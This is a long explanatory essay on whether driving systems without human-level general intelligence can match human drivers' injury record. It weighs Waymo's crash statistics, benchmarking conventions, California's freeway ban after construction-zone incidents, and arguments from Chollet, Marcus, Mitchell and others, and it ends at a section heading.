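# Whether driving systems without human-level general intelligence can match human drivers' injury record

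## What the question asks and how injury records are counted

An automated driving system uses sensors and software to steer, brake and accelerate a vehicle in place of a person. In several American cities, such systems carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the leading fleet. By Waymo's own count, through June 2026 its cars had about 95 percent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. California's Department of Motor Vehicles nonetheless barred the cars from the state's freeways in November 2026. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three of them had driven into a construction zone on November 5, and that the department considered such repeated incursions "an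 imminent hazard to public safety".

The two facts are compatible. Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets (roads other than freeways), and the company says the construction-zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not appear in any injury record. The encounters do affect how far that record applies to roads and situations it doesn't cover. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), said the data show automated vehicles are safer than human drivers, but he also said of such a vehicle that "many times, it can't understand context."

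People disagree about whether a car has to understand context to injure fewer people than human drivers do. Some hold that driving is a bounded problem that a specialised system can learn well enough. Others hold that driving draws on everything a person knows, so a machine could drive as safely as people only if it could think roughly as broadly as they do.

### Narrow systems, general intelligence and where a car may drive

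A narrow driving system is software that can drive but cannot do the wide range of other intellectual tasks a person can. Human-level general intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. A machine with this ability would be an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. A task is AGI-complete if any system that can solve it can also solve everything a general intelligence can. Some driving systems might be neither narrow nor AGI. For example, one that relied on a broad general-purpose model might be too versatile to count as narrow but still fall well short of human-level general intelligence.

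The usual classification of driving systems comes from the engineering body SAE, as *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) explains. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its own speed but a human driver must watch it continuously, so a Level 2 crash record reflects the driver and the system together and cannot show how well the system would drive alone. A Level 4 system drives without a human driver, but only within its operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds and weather in which its maker intends it to work. Waymo's service, which is confined to certain cities, fits this description. A Level 5 system would drive itself anywhere a person could drive.

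Rider-only miles are those a vehicle drives with no human driver or safety monitor inside. A mile still counts as rider-only if the car receives remote assistance, in which a person at another location responds to queries sent by the car or suggests a path. Waymo says its version lets the car get additional information in "challenging or uncommon situations".

Those uncommon situations make up the long tail, the many kinds of driving situation that are each rare but together not negligible. The forum post *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* (kraemahz, 2022) gives a fair sample: sinkholes, landslide debris, eroded road edges, people who box a car in or throw paint at its cameras, and thieves who pose as road workers.

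### Three readings of "injury record"

The main measure below is the injury-crash rate, the number of vehicles per million miles driven that are involved in crashes with a reported injury, regardless of fault. The human benchmark is the rate at which human-driven vehicles are in crashes of a given severity, on roads matched as closely as possible to those the fleet drives. Parity means an injury-crash rate no higher than the human benchmark. These definitions leave open which miles to compare, and people who argue about driverless cars often have different miles in mind.

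People who think narrow systems can match human drivers' injury record usually mean the record per mile on the roads a fleet serves. Waymo makes this kind of comparison using human crashes from the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road it compares, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so the same fleet could look dangerous or excellent depending on which city's benchmark is used. The benchmark still can't account for the higher risk of late-night driving, because the mileage data are annual averages.

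The served-roads record has a more basic limit: the operator or a regulator decides which roads are in it. Matching the human benchmark to those roads keeps a fleet from looking safer just because its streets are easy, but it cannot correct for the fleet's absence from the places where it would do worst relative to people. If a company withdraws from freeways because its cars mishandle construction zones, the decision is sensible from the public's point of view, but the company's later injury rate excludes those failures and covers a smaller driving task.

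People who think driving needs general intelligence usually mean the injury record per mile across all the roads and weather that people drive in. kraemahz defined the problem as unsupervised driving "through arbitrary road systems" and granted that Waymo can operate in constrained urban environments. Nobody has a driverless record that broad. The cities in Waymo's comparison get no appreciable snowfall, and about 41 percent of the 39,254 people who died on American roads in 2024 died in rural areas. Human benchmarks are becoming broader. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, extended earlier work on surface streets to freeways.

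Even on the all-roads reading, the record is an average, so a system could be worse than people at some things and still reach parity. kraemahz asked whether better driving in normal traffic might offset "subhuman performance in extrema". Suppose, using invented numbers, that unusual situations account for 2 percent of human drivers' injury crashes, and that a system crashes ten times as often as people in those situations but 80 percent less often in all others. Its rate is 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.2, or about 0.4 of the human rate. If the share of unusual situations rises from 2 to 10 percent, the same system's rate is 1.18 times the human rate. The result therefore depends a good deal on what share of injuries comes from unusual situations, and on how badly both the system and people handle them. In a comment on kraemahz's post, a reader called quanticle doubted that humans handle blocked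 lanes and thrown paint especially well either.

A public-health official would care about the yearly national total, which depends on how widely driverless cars spread as well as how safely they drive. Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026, and Americans drive about 12,000 times that distance in a year. At that scale, even a fleet that never hurt anyone would hardly change the national total, so a nearly unchanged total is not evidence for or against parity. For forecasts that driverless cars will sharply cut road deaths to come true, the cars must reach parity and also drive a very large number of miles, many of them on roads that no fleet yet serves.

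### Three claims that people run together

A single clear example would prove the modest claim that narrow driving systems can match human drivers' injury record. Failures to date would not refute it, since a later system might succeed.

The claim that narrow systems already match human drivers' injury record needs support from crash counts, mileage and a fair benchmark. It can be true on the roads the systems serve and false or untested elsewhere. The systems must also be narrow for the claim to hold. If their safety depended on a general model, or on remote staff who stepped in at difficult moments, the record might be just as good but would be much weaker evidence of what narrow software can do.

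The strongest claim is that driving as safely as a human is AGI-complete, so any system that reached parity would be generally intelligent. This is a claim about the nature of the task, and crash statistics test it only indirectly. If a fleet reaches parity, someone who accepts the claim can conclude that its software has human-level general intelligence, which is hard to believe of a program that only drives. Or they can say that they never meant parity on selected city streets. The second response, which matches kraemahz's framing, is legitimate, but the claim then makes no prediction about the injury record of a fleet that stays inside its operational design domain. A third possibility is that safe driving everywhere requires considerably more than a narrow system but considerably less than everything a person can do.

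### The national figures and the average driver

The latest year with complete official figures is 2024. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives 39,254 deaths, an estimated 2.42 million people injured and 3.294 trillion miles driven. That is 1.19 deaths and 74 injured people per 100 million miles. Police recorded about 6.18 million crashes. Of these, 36,297 were fatal, about 1.68 million caused injuries but no deaths, and the rest damaged only property.

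Deaths have fallen since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates 36,640 deaths over about 3.32 trillion miles, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. For January to March 2026, NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* projects 7,770 deaths, 4.3 percent fewer than in the same months a year earlier. A benchmark drawn from older years is therefore probably a little too lenient on a fleet driving now, at least for deaths.

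These averages include drunk, distracted and drowsy drivers, so a system could match them without being as safe as a sober, rested and attentive driver. In 2024, 30 percent of deaths occurred in crashes where at least one driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 grams per decilitre or more. Crashes with a distracted driver accounted for 8.2 percent of deaths, and crashes with a drowsy driver for 1.6 percent. These categories can overlap, so the percentages should not be added together.

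It is hard to say how much lower, because nobody measures the miles that people drive drunk or tired. Waymo gives this as one reason for using all drivers in its benchmark. Its better reason is that driverless cars would replace the average mix of drivers. Excluding every death in a crash with an alcohol-impaired driver leaves 70 percent of deaths, spread over somewhat fewer miles, so the death rate for the remaining driving is, roughly, at least 70 percent of the average. Including drunk drivers in the average might therefore explain a fleet's whole lead if its death rate were only slightly below average, but not if it were 80 percent below.

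### How to count a crash

A crash record depends first on how severe a crash must be to count. American police reports grade injuries by letter, with K for killed and A for an incapacitating injury, and Waymo's "serious injury or worse" category includes both. If deaths were left out, a technology that turned serious injuries into fatal ones would appear to make roads safer. Waymo also reports crashes with any injury and crashes in which an airbag went off. In each category it grades a crash by the worst outcome for anyone involved, so a pedestrian's broken leg counts even if the car was empty. The federal count of deaths includes only people who die within 30 days of the crash.

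The data on fleets and on human drivers also come from different sources. A standing federal order requires operators of automated vehicles to report their crashes, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the reporting threshold is far lower than the one for police reports. About 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour, and human drivers seldom call the police over such minor collisions. A fleet's reports therefore include many minor collisions that would be missing from the police data on human drivers, so the useful comparisons count only crashes that caused an injury or deployed an airbag.

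Even some injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32 percent go unreported. If that is right, the true human rate is about 1.47 times the recorded one. Waymo makes this correction for crashes with any injury but not for the serious-injury and airbag benchmarks. The correction favours Waymo's fleet, and it is less certain than the rest of the calculation because it comes from several national sources and may not hold in a particular city. Waymo's confidence intervals do not include this uncertainty. The definition of an injury can change the totals as much as the correction does. The National Safety Council estimates 4.9 million medically consulted injuries for 2024, twice the official number of people injured.

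A fair comparison also has to count crashed vehicles, rather than crashes, for both human drivers and driverless cars. Suppose two human drivers each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, or half a crash per 100 miles. But two vehicles crashed, so the rate is one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. If a driverless car travels 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet, its operator also records one crashed vehicle in 100 miles. Comparing that figure with the human drivers' half a crash per 100 miles makes the driverless car look twice as dangerous, even though it had one collision in 100 miles, the same as each of the two human drivers.

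The mistake is easy to make, since official summaries tend to lead with crashes or with people. For non-fatal injury crashes in the United States in 2024 the three units give quite different rates (the last column is simple division by the miles driven):

| Unit | Total in 2024 | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 1,676,700 | 0.51 |
| Vehicles in those crashes | 3,074,500 | 0.93 |
| People injured | 2,422,195 | 0.74 |

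A fleet exactly as safe as the national average would seem 1.8 times as bad as human drivers if the figure for crashes were the benchmark. The federal reports on automated vehicles give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt, so nobody can use them to calculate injured people per mile, which might seem the most natural measure of harm.

Police data omit vehicles that made no contact in a crash, so Waymo excludes crashes in which its car touched nothing to match, even when someone alleges that the car contributed. If a driverless car stopped oddly and caused two others to collide, the comparison would leave it out. The rule treats human drivers the same way, but it would hide a difference if driverless cars provoked such crashes more often than people do.

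Conventions of this kind now have some backing from outside the industry. Waymo staff wrote the early benchmark paper, *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023), but *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), which sets out recommendations for such studies, has co-authors from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and several universities. These recommendations can't make up for missing mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* points out that crash rates can't be calculated without mileage, which in practice is available for only a few operators.

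## The case that narrow problem solving is enough

The case for narrow systems requires only that they match human drivers' injury record, not that they drive as people do or handle everything people handle. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who doubts that AGI is near, accepts that a self-driving car "does not need to have general human level intelligence". He calls such a car a lower bound on human-level intelligence, meaning that a machine with the full range of human abilities could drive, but a machine that can drive may be able to do little else. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* lists self-driving software as an example of narrow AI, alongside the chess program Deep Blue. This classification doesn't show that the software is safe, so the case depends on particular features of driving.

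### Few controls, a stable goal and little time

A driver steers, accelerates and brakes, and has a few extras such as indicators and a horn. The goal is also easy to state: reach the destination without hitting anyone, follow the traffic rules and don't hold everybody up. Engineers can turn this into a calculation. In The Michigan Engineer's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses “prescience and patience”* (2025), Dolgov explains that recent Waymo papers use an equation from his doctoral thesis, the state-action value function. Its standard form is

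Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here, s is the current situation and a is the action the car takes now. Each r is a score for one moment of the trip, with a little credit for progress and a heavy penalty for a collision. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so later moments count less. E is the average over the ways events might unfold if the car takes action a and then follows its usual strategy. A planner built on this function chooses the available action with the highest value.

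The equation has the same form on an empty street and a crowded one, which is some support for calling driving a bounded problem. But a short list of controls doesn't make a task narrow, since a person who only answers yes-or-no questions may still need to know almost anything. The hard part of driving is inside the E, where the software has to predict what other people will do.

TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* gives the example of a school pickup zone, where a driver slows because of the children on the pavement, the double-parked parents and a general sense that different social rules apply. Amnon Shashua, who leads Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, says that planning among other road users takes far more training data than perception does, so the company makes heavy use of simulation. A defender of the narrow view can accept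 all of this, because software could learn how double-parked parents behave without having a parent's other abilities.

Most driving decisions are short, which is another reason to think that a specialised system could make them. ChristianKl, commenting on kraemahz's forum post, wrote that a car has to make only "the kinds of decisions that humans make in a few seconds" and so can skip many tasks that an AGI could do. People can't work through a long chain of reasoning in that time, so they rely on trained reactions, which machine learning is good at producing. The forum thread *Self driving cars are still decades away* includes the stronger claim that nobody reasons deliberately in under a second, and the objection that only the most basic driving actions are that quick.

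The objection is fair, and the premise can safely be applied only to most decisions, not all of them. A driver who meets a half-closed road may have ten seconds to think, or may stop and take a minute, and even a fast reaction can depend on general knowledge that took years to acquire. ChristianKl also recalled Elon Musk saying that Tesla had needed to make its car's intelligence far more general than it first expected. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that Waymo's design uses both fast-thinking and slow-thinking AI to predict what other road users will do.

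Some driving problems that seem to call for general intelligence may have simpler solutions. In the same discussion, quanticle wrote that "The solution here isn't AGI" when people box a car in or stand in its path. Quanticle argued that the designer should recognize that the rules people follow differ from the written ones, and build the car "to do the human thing rather than the strictly legal thing". That would help wherever the informal rule is regular enough to learn, but the problem of context remains where drivers have to work out which informal rule applies.

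### Steady attention and the option to refuse

Software doesn't drink, get sleepy or look at a phone. The advantage is considerable but limited, since on the 2024 figures never drinking would by itself still leave a system with roughly 70 percent of the average death rate. To do much better it must also see more or react sooner than an attentive person. (How many injury crashes come from lapses of every kind is a separate matter, for which crash investigations give better evidence than death totals.)

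Better sensors could supply part of that further gain. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls a mixture of sensor types "indispensable". Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs the company's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that visibility was far better with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) together than with one or more of them removed. If he is right, some of the safety comes from equipment that no human driver has. Waymo has an interest in saying so, since Tesla relies on cameras alone, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour its head start.

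A driverless car can also slow down or stop in fog or floodwater, where a person who is late for work may press on, and its operator can take it off a whole class of road. In November 2026, after California barred its cars from the state's freeways, Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, as Kelety reported, and kept testing there only with trained staff at the wheel.

A robotaxi that refuses to drive on some roads is less useful. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving technology, said in remarks carried by WFTV that robotaxis need freeways to reach airports, which make up "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock". Stopping can also cause problems. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* describes San Francisco officials' anger at robotaxis that repeatedly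 blocked emergency vehicles. A forum commenter called Viliam expected criminals to exploit the cars' tendency to stop by standing in the road, or by propping up cardboard figures that the software would mistake for people. Injury-crash rates leave out most of these problems, so a car that stops too readily can look very safe on that measure and still be a poor taxi.

### One correction for every car

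An operator that finds a fault in its driving software can correct it in every car it runs, whereas a human driver who learns from a near miss makes only one car safer. In *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), who both work at Mobileye, require developers to capture and fix reproducible mistakes immediately, without making the system worse elsewhere. They argue that one enormous neural network is badly suited to the job because retraining it to remove one error can damage what it had already learned, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. They prefer learned components inside a conventionally engineered system, and they cite evidence from language models that small dedicated models can beat much larger ones at well-defined tasks.

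Developers have since moved some way from that design. Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo began with many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for telling when a light turned green, and gradually shifted to fewer, larger ones. He says that "pure end-to-end systems", in which a single network turns raw sensor data into steering commands, cannot meet Waymo's safety bar. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such systems and say the systems are capable of humanlike reasoning. A system made of a few large models can still be narrow if driving is all it can do, so the trend doesn't refute the case for narrow problem solving. But it weakens the idea that a collection of small, separate skills will be enough.

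Construction zones have been a fairly hard test of Waymo's ability to correct an error across its whole fleet. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into closed areas. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles because the software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that freeway driving resumed in July. In November three cars entered a closure on Route 101, which California's Department of Motor Vehicles noted was after Waymo's corrective actions.

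So the company could instantly correct every car and still not remove the problem, because the correction covers only what the engineers understood about the fault, and the next closure may be laid out differently. Cars with the same software can also make the same mistakes. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the driver behind may read it correctly, but three cars running the same software all drove into the closure. Steady progress over many rounds of correction is still possible, but evidence from fleet logs is needed to show whether the cars are running out of unfamiliar situations.

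### How much weakness the total allows

Because parity concerns a total, a system can afford some weakness in rare situations. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's other co-chief executive, relied on this when she described the technology, in Baron's report, as "not perfection" but safer than human drivers. The trade-off is simple to write down. Let t be the share of human drivers' injuries that arise in unusual situations. Let c be the system's injury rate relative to people in ordinary situations, and m its relative rate in unusual ones. For every injury that human drivers would have had, the system has c(1 − t) in ordinary situations and mt in unusual ones, which gives

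overall ratio = c(1 − t) + mt

The system reaches parity when this ratio is 1 or less. Solving for m gives the worst performance in unusual situations that still allows parity:

m = 1 + (1 − c)(1 − t)/t

Suppose, for illustration, that t is 0.05 and c is 0.1. Ordinary situations then contribute 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, which leaves 0.905 for unusual ones. Since 0.905 / 0.05 is about 18, the system could injure people about 18 times as often as human drivers do in unusual situations and still match their overall record. If t is 0.3 and c stays at 0.1, the limit falls to about 3. The table gives the break-even value of m for other invented values of t and c.

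| Share of human injuries in unusual situations (t) | c = 0.1 | c = 0.4 | c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18.1 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The right-hand column roughly describes a system whose only advantage over human drivers is that it never drives drunk. Such a system could do somewhat worse than people in rare situations and still match their injury record, but not much worse if those situations account for a third of injuries. The case that narrow problem solving is enough is therefore much stronger for a system that is several times better than people in everyday traffic.

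The term t is a share of injuries, not of miles or situations. A kind of event that comes up once in 50,000 miles can have a large t if people often get hurt in it, and a common event that rarely injures anyone can have a t close to zero. The term m reflects both how often the cars get into unusual situations and how they behave in them. Turning back from a flooded street lowers m, while driving into a closure that nearly every person would have avoided raises it. For events that people nearly always avoid, t may be tiny and m enormous, so it is better to look at the product mt, which is the number of injuries the system causes or suffers in unusual situations for each injury that people have overall.

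The formula can also be used to estimate an upper limit on m from a known record. Waymo (2026) reported that through March 2026 its cars were in 82 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers in the same areas, an overall ratio of 0.18. Ordinary driving can't contribute less than zero, so mt is at most 0.18. If t on those streets is 0.05, m is at most 3.6. If t is 0.3, m is at most 0.6, which would mean the cars also do better than people in unusual situations. If the company's figure is right, its cars probably haven't performed disastrously in the unusual situations they have met on city streets, but the figure puts no limit on m for freeways or snow.

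The public may demand more than parity. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect that society will not tolerate "lapses of judgement" from a self-driving car, even though human drivers fail to yield or drive while impaired. If they are right, a fleet could reach parity and still lose permission to operate because its remaining crashes look stupid. That would block deployment, but it wouldn't show that the fleet had failed to match the human record.

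### Skill without general intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) offers the best theoretical support for the view that narrow problem solving is enough, though it also contains a warning for that view. It separates skill at a task from intelligence, which it defines as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. Developers can therefore make a system more skilled without making it more intelligent, either by building in their own knowledge of the task or by adding training data until the system has met something close to almost every case.

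Chollet's example is a kind of lookup table that stores many situations, each with a suitable action. In a new situation, it finds the nearest stored one and repeats that action. With enough entries, the table could do well at any video game, because developers can generate unlimited practice. Adding entries does not improve its ability to handle situations far from those it has stored.

Chollet draws a similar lesson from chess. In the 1970s many people thought playing chess well required the whole range of rational thought, since human players plan, evaluate and learn from study. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without most of those abilities, and the work that went into it carried over to little except similar board games. He concludes that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

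By this argument, a good injury record doesn't show that a driving system is AGI. ARC Prize, which runs a series of tests that grew out of the paper, defines AGI as a system that "can match the learning efficiency of humans". A car that needed far more practice than a learner driver gets would not meet that definition, no matter how few people it injured.

Chollet ranks systems by how far they can generalise, meaning how well they handle unfamiliar situations. The lowest level covers programs that face no uncertainty, such as one that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible sequence of moves. The next level, local generalisation, is the ability to handle new examples of a familiar kind, as when an image classifier labels a new photograph of a cat. Broad generalisation covers a whole field of activity, including situations that the system's makers could not have foreseen.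 Extreme generalisation, which in its human form he calls generality, extends to entirely new tasks, and only living things had shown it when he wrote.

Chollet classes Level 5 driving, meaning driving anywhere a person can, as broad generalisation. That falls short of generality on his scale, so it does not require AGI. But it is a full step above local generalisation, which is all he credited to the deep learning of 2019. Such systems could reach any level of skill only by sampling the possible situations densely, which he called "impractical" for Level 5 driving. He cited a finding that 30 million training situations had not been enough to teach a network to drive by plain imitation. Supporters of narrow systems therefore can't simply claim that more data will enable a car to drive everywhere.

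Proponents can argue that a system doesn't have to drive everywhere to match human drivers' injury record. Chollet's remarks concern Level 5, whereas a Level 4 operator chooses where its cars drive. A few cities that it has mapped in detail, and that its cars cross thousands of times a day, present a much smaller range of situations to sample than all the world's roads. Engineers can also foresee many rare situations. Chollet distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are also new to its developers. Sinkholes and thrown paint are new only to the system, since kraemahz could list them, and developers can stage or simulate such events in advance. Situations that nobody foresaw remain a problem, as do foreseen ones, such as construction zones, that the software still misreads.

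People drawn to the narrow view don't always hold it firmly. *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?* starts from the intuition that self-driving should be "relatively low-hanging fruit" on the way to AI that can do everything, but it also calls it "highly plausible" that driving is an AGI-level problem, or much closer to one than the intuition suggests. Dolgov, who has more experience with the problem than almost anyone, declined in The Michigan Engineer to predict when Level 5 would arrive. He said the hard part was building confidence that the technology could handle any situation in any condition.

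### When the software does not know it is out of its depth

The parity arithmetic is sound, but nobody knows t or m for a set of roads until a fleet has driven them. Estimates of t have to come from studies of human crashes, and they will vary with the kind of road. Mawakana told a technology conference that on freeways "the edge cases are different", and Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineering director, said in Baron's report that higher speeds make collisions more severe. A reassuring value of mt from city streets therefore may not hold on freeways.

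Measuring m takes many miles of driving because the situations it covers are rare. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in Phoenix have 1.95 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles. If 5 percent of those came from unusual situations, human drivers would have about one such vehicle every 10 million miles. A system 18 times worse in these situations would have about 1.8 per million miles, so the company could detect the problem fairly soon, but only after people had been hurt. Distinguishing a system that matches human drivers in these situations from one that is twice as bad would take many tens of millions of miles, and the company would have to start counting again whenever it began driving on a new kind of road.

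Slowing, stopping or refusing to drive was supposed to keep m down in the meantime, but a car can do these things only if its software recognises that something is wrong. Suppose the software recognises a share d of unusual situations (weighted by the injuries people suffer in them) and, by driving cautiously, has half the human injury rate in those. In the rest it drives as normal and has 30 times the human rate. Then m = 0.5d + 30(1 − d). With c at 0.1 and t at 0.05, the system reaches parity if it recognises about 40 percent of unusual situations. With t at 0.3, it must recognise about 91 percent. These numbers are also invented, but they show how much the narrow case can depend on the software's ability to recognise unusual situations.

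Waymo's recent failures look like failures of recognition. Elliot Slade, a passenger whose car went through a construction zone in May 2026, told CBS News that there were signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up". The same report lists cars that entered flooded streets in Georgia and Texas, and others that passed school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. More skilful manoeuvring wouldn't have helped, because each car was physically able to stop but its software had apparently not registered that it needed to.

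A defender of the narrow view can reply that m measures injuries rather than mistakes, and that Waymo reports nobody was hurt in the November encounters. This reply has some merit, because many alarming mistakes may do little harm. But a handful of harmless incursions is weak evidence that m is low. If one incursion in a hundred injured somebody, there would still be about a 90 percent chance that ten incursions injured nobody.

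However, people can also spot problems that a car's software misses. In California, a regulator and the company saw a pattern across several incidents and took the cars off the freeways before anyone had reported an injury from the November incursions. Such oversight can protect a fleet's injury record even when individual cars can't detect when they've reached their limits, provided that the early failures are mild and visible enough for people to act in time.

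## The case that safe driving needs general intelligence

In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway construction zones. People who think safe driving needs general intelligence doubt that collecting more examples of construction zones will ever be enough. In their view, new situations will always turn up on the road, and human drivers handle them with knowledge they mostly gained outside the car.

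### Roads as an open world

In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeats an argument from a 2016 interview. He said then that driverless cars did well in common situations but had trouble with unfamiliar ones, because the software relied on memorised examples where a person would reason. A driver who knows little about parades can still see a lot of people and decide to wait, but software trained to recognise individual pedestrians might fail to interpret the crowd. Marcus published the essay in August 2023, just after a driverless car got stuck in concrete, and concluded that "there's always something new" however much data developers collect. He also conceded that snow and rain had become less of a problem since 2016, so ordinary development had reduced some of the difficulties he originally listed.

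Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, observes in *Snowmen can’t walk — but your Tesla thinks they can* (The Next Web, 2021; first published at Aeon) that a driver will roll over a paper bag, swerve around broken glass and stop for a dog, but carry on towards a flock of pigeons because the birds will fly away. A ball bouncing into the street means a child may run after it. These judgements depend on knowing about glass, birds and children, and people learn very little of that by driving.

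Gill Pratt of the Toyota Research Institute says the hardest thing to predict is what other people will do. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Masterminds Behind Toyota’s Self-Driving Cars Say AI Still Has a Way to Go*, he compares a mother holding a child's hand at a red light with two teenagers carrying skateboards. He expects the mother to wait and is much less sure of the teenagers, and he says he knows this from being human, not from studying 100,000 cases. Pratt grants that a network could learn the difference from suitable training data, but says "you'd have to know to do it." His colleague Wolfram Burgard partly answers him in the same interview, saying that hand-written rules about teenagers are very hard to tune and that deep learning's strength is finding such patterns among a huge number of features. If Burgard is right, engineers don't always have to think of a distinction before the software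 can learn it, although the recorded data must still contain enough examples.

Drivers also have to interpret improvised signs. Sullivan (2026), in *As AI enteres the real world, it's going to crash into the Plateau Effect*, quotes Road & Track's account of the incidents behind Waymo's June recall. Six times in April, cars in Phoenix passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned freeway construction zones. Seven times in May, cars in San Francisco drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Sullivan calls this a "ridiculous engineering failure" because highway construction is common. That criticism is fair, but it makes the incidents weaker evidence that driving needs general intelligence, since Waymo may have prepared badly for a common event. On the open-world reading, construction zones are common, but the arrangement of signs, cones and workers is different at nearly every one.

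Driving safely sometimes requires breaking a traffic rule. In a comment on kraemahz's post, ChristianKl relayed an example from a woman who grew up in Karachi. Drivers there who are waiting at a red light will run it if the road is fairly empty and a motorcycle tries to pull up beside them, because the rider may be a mugger. A person who understands robbery can work this out in any city, but a system without that understanding would need someone to supply the rule for each city that has the problem. ChristianKl added that a driverless car would have one advantage in this situation, because it would not respond to a mugger's gun.

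Engineers usually deal with this variety by starting with the most common cases. Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017) describes building a system for those cases and refining it until it covers perhaps 99.9 percent of all cases. For driving, that threshold is too low. Suppose a car meets one potentially dangerous situation per mile and handles 99.9 percent of them correctly, so it fails once every 1,000 miles. By Waymo's benchmark, human-driven vehicles in San Francisco travel about 149,000 miles for each one involved in an injury crash. The car would match that record only if no more than about one in 149 of its failures injured anybody. In Phoenix, the limit would be about one in 513.

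In *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, strangecosmos quotes a 2025 interview with Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on AI for driving. Karpathy described progress as a "march of nines", in which each further nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes about as much work as the last, and said that self-driving cars were "nowhere near done". His account implies that automating driving is extremely laborious, but not that it requires general intelligence, since the same methods may be able to achieve more nines.

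### How much intelligence would be enough

Claims that safe driving needs general intelligence vary in strength. The AGI-complete claim is that only a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities could drive safely everywhere that people drive. In a post, kraemahz raised this as a question and argued that a vehicle driving in an unconstrained environment must be able to "predict agent-agent dynamics", or how road users, including those who mean the vehicle harm, will act in response to one another.

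A weaker claim is that a car needs common sense, meaning broad everyday knowledge and the ability to apply it in new circumstances, but not the ability to write a novel or prove a theorem. Mitchell argues for this in her essay and says that neither more training data nor explicit rules for unusual situations are likely to solve the problem. Marcus's position is similar, since he wants developers to look for new methods that can reason about outliers.

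The sensor claim, which is narrower still, is that a car needs general intelligence only if it has to rely on cheap sensors such as cameras, because a car that can measure distances precisely can stay safe mostly through ordinary physics calculations.

The views of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, are useful evidence because he changed his mind about how hard self-driving is. Gizmodo reported that in 2020 he said there were "no fundamental challenges remaining" for Level 5 driving, only many small problems and the work of putting everything together. In late April 2021 he tweeted that "a major part of real-world AI has to be solved" for unsupervised driving to work everywhere. Fox Business' *Tesla’s Elon Musk on why self-driving cars are not mainstream yet* reports this tweet along with similar remarks from an earnings call, where he called self-driving one of the hardest technical problems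 there had ever been. On July 3, 2021, in a tweet that Information Age reproduced, he wrote that he "Didn't expect it to be so hard" and that "Nothing has more degrees of freedom than reality."

Musk's admission carries some weight because he had predicted success. But he also had a commercial reason to describe the problem as one of advanced AI, since he told investors on the same call that Tesla was probably building the most advanced real-world AI anywhere. His statement fits the common-sense claim better than the AGI-complete claim, because he referred only to "a major part" of AI, and only to AI that deals with the physical world.

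### Common sense and judgement

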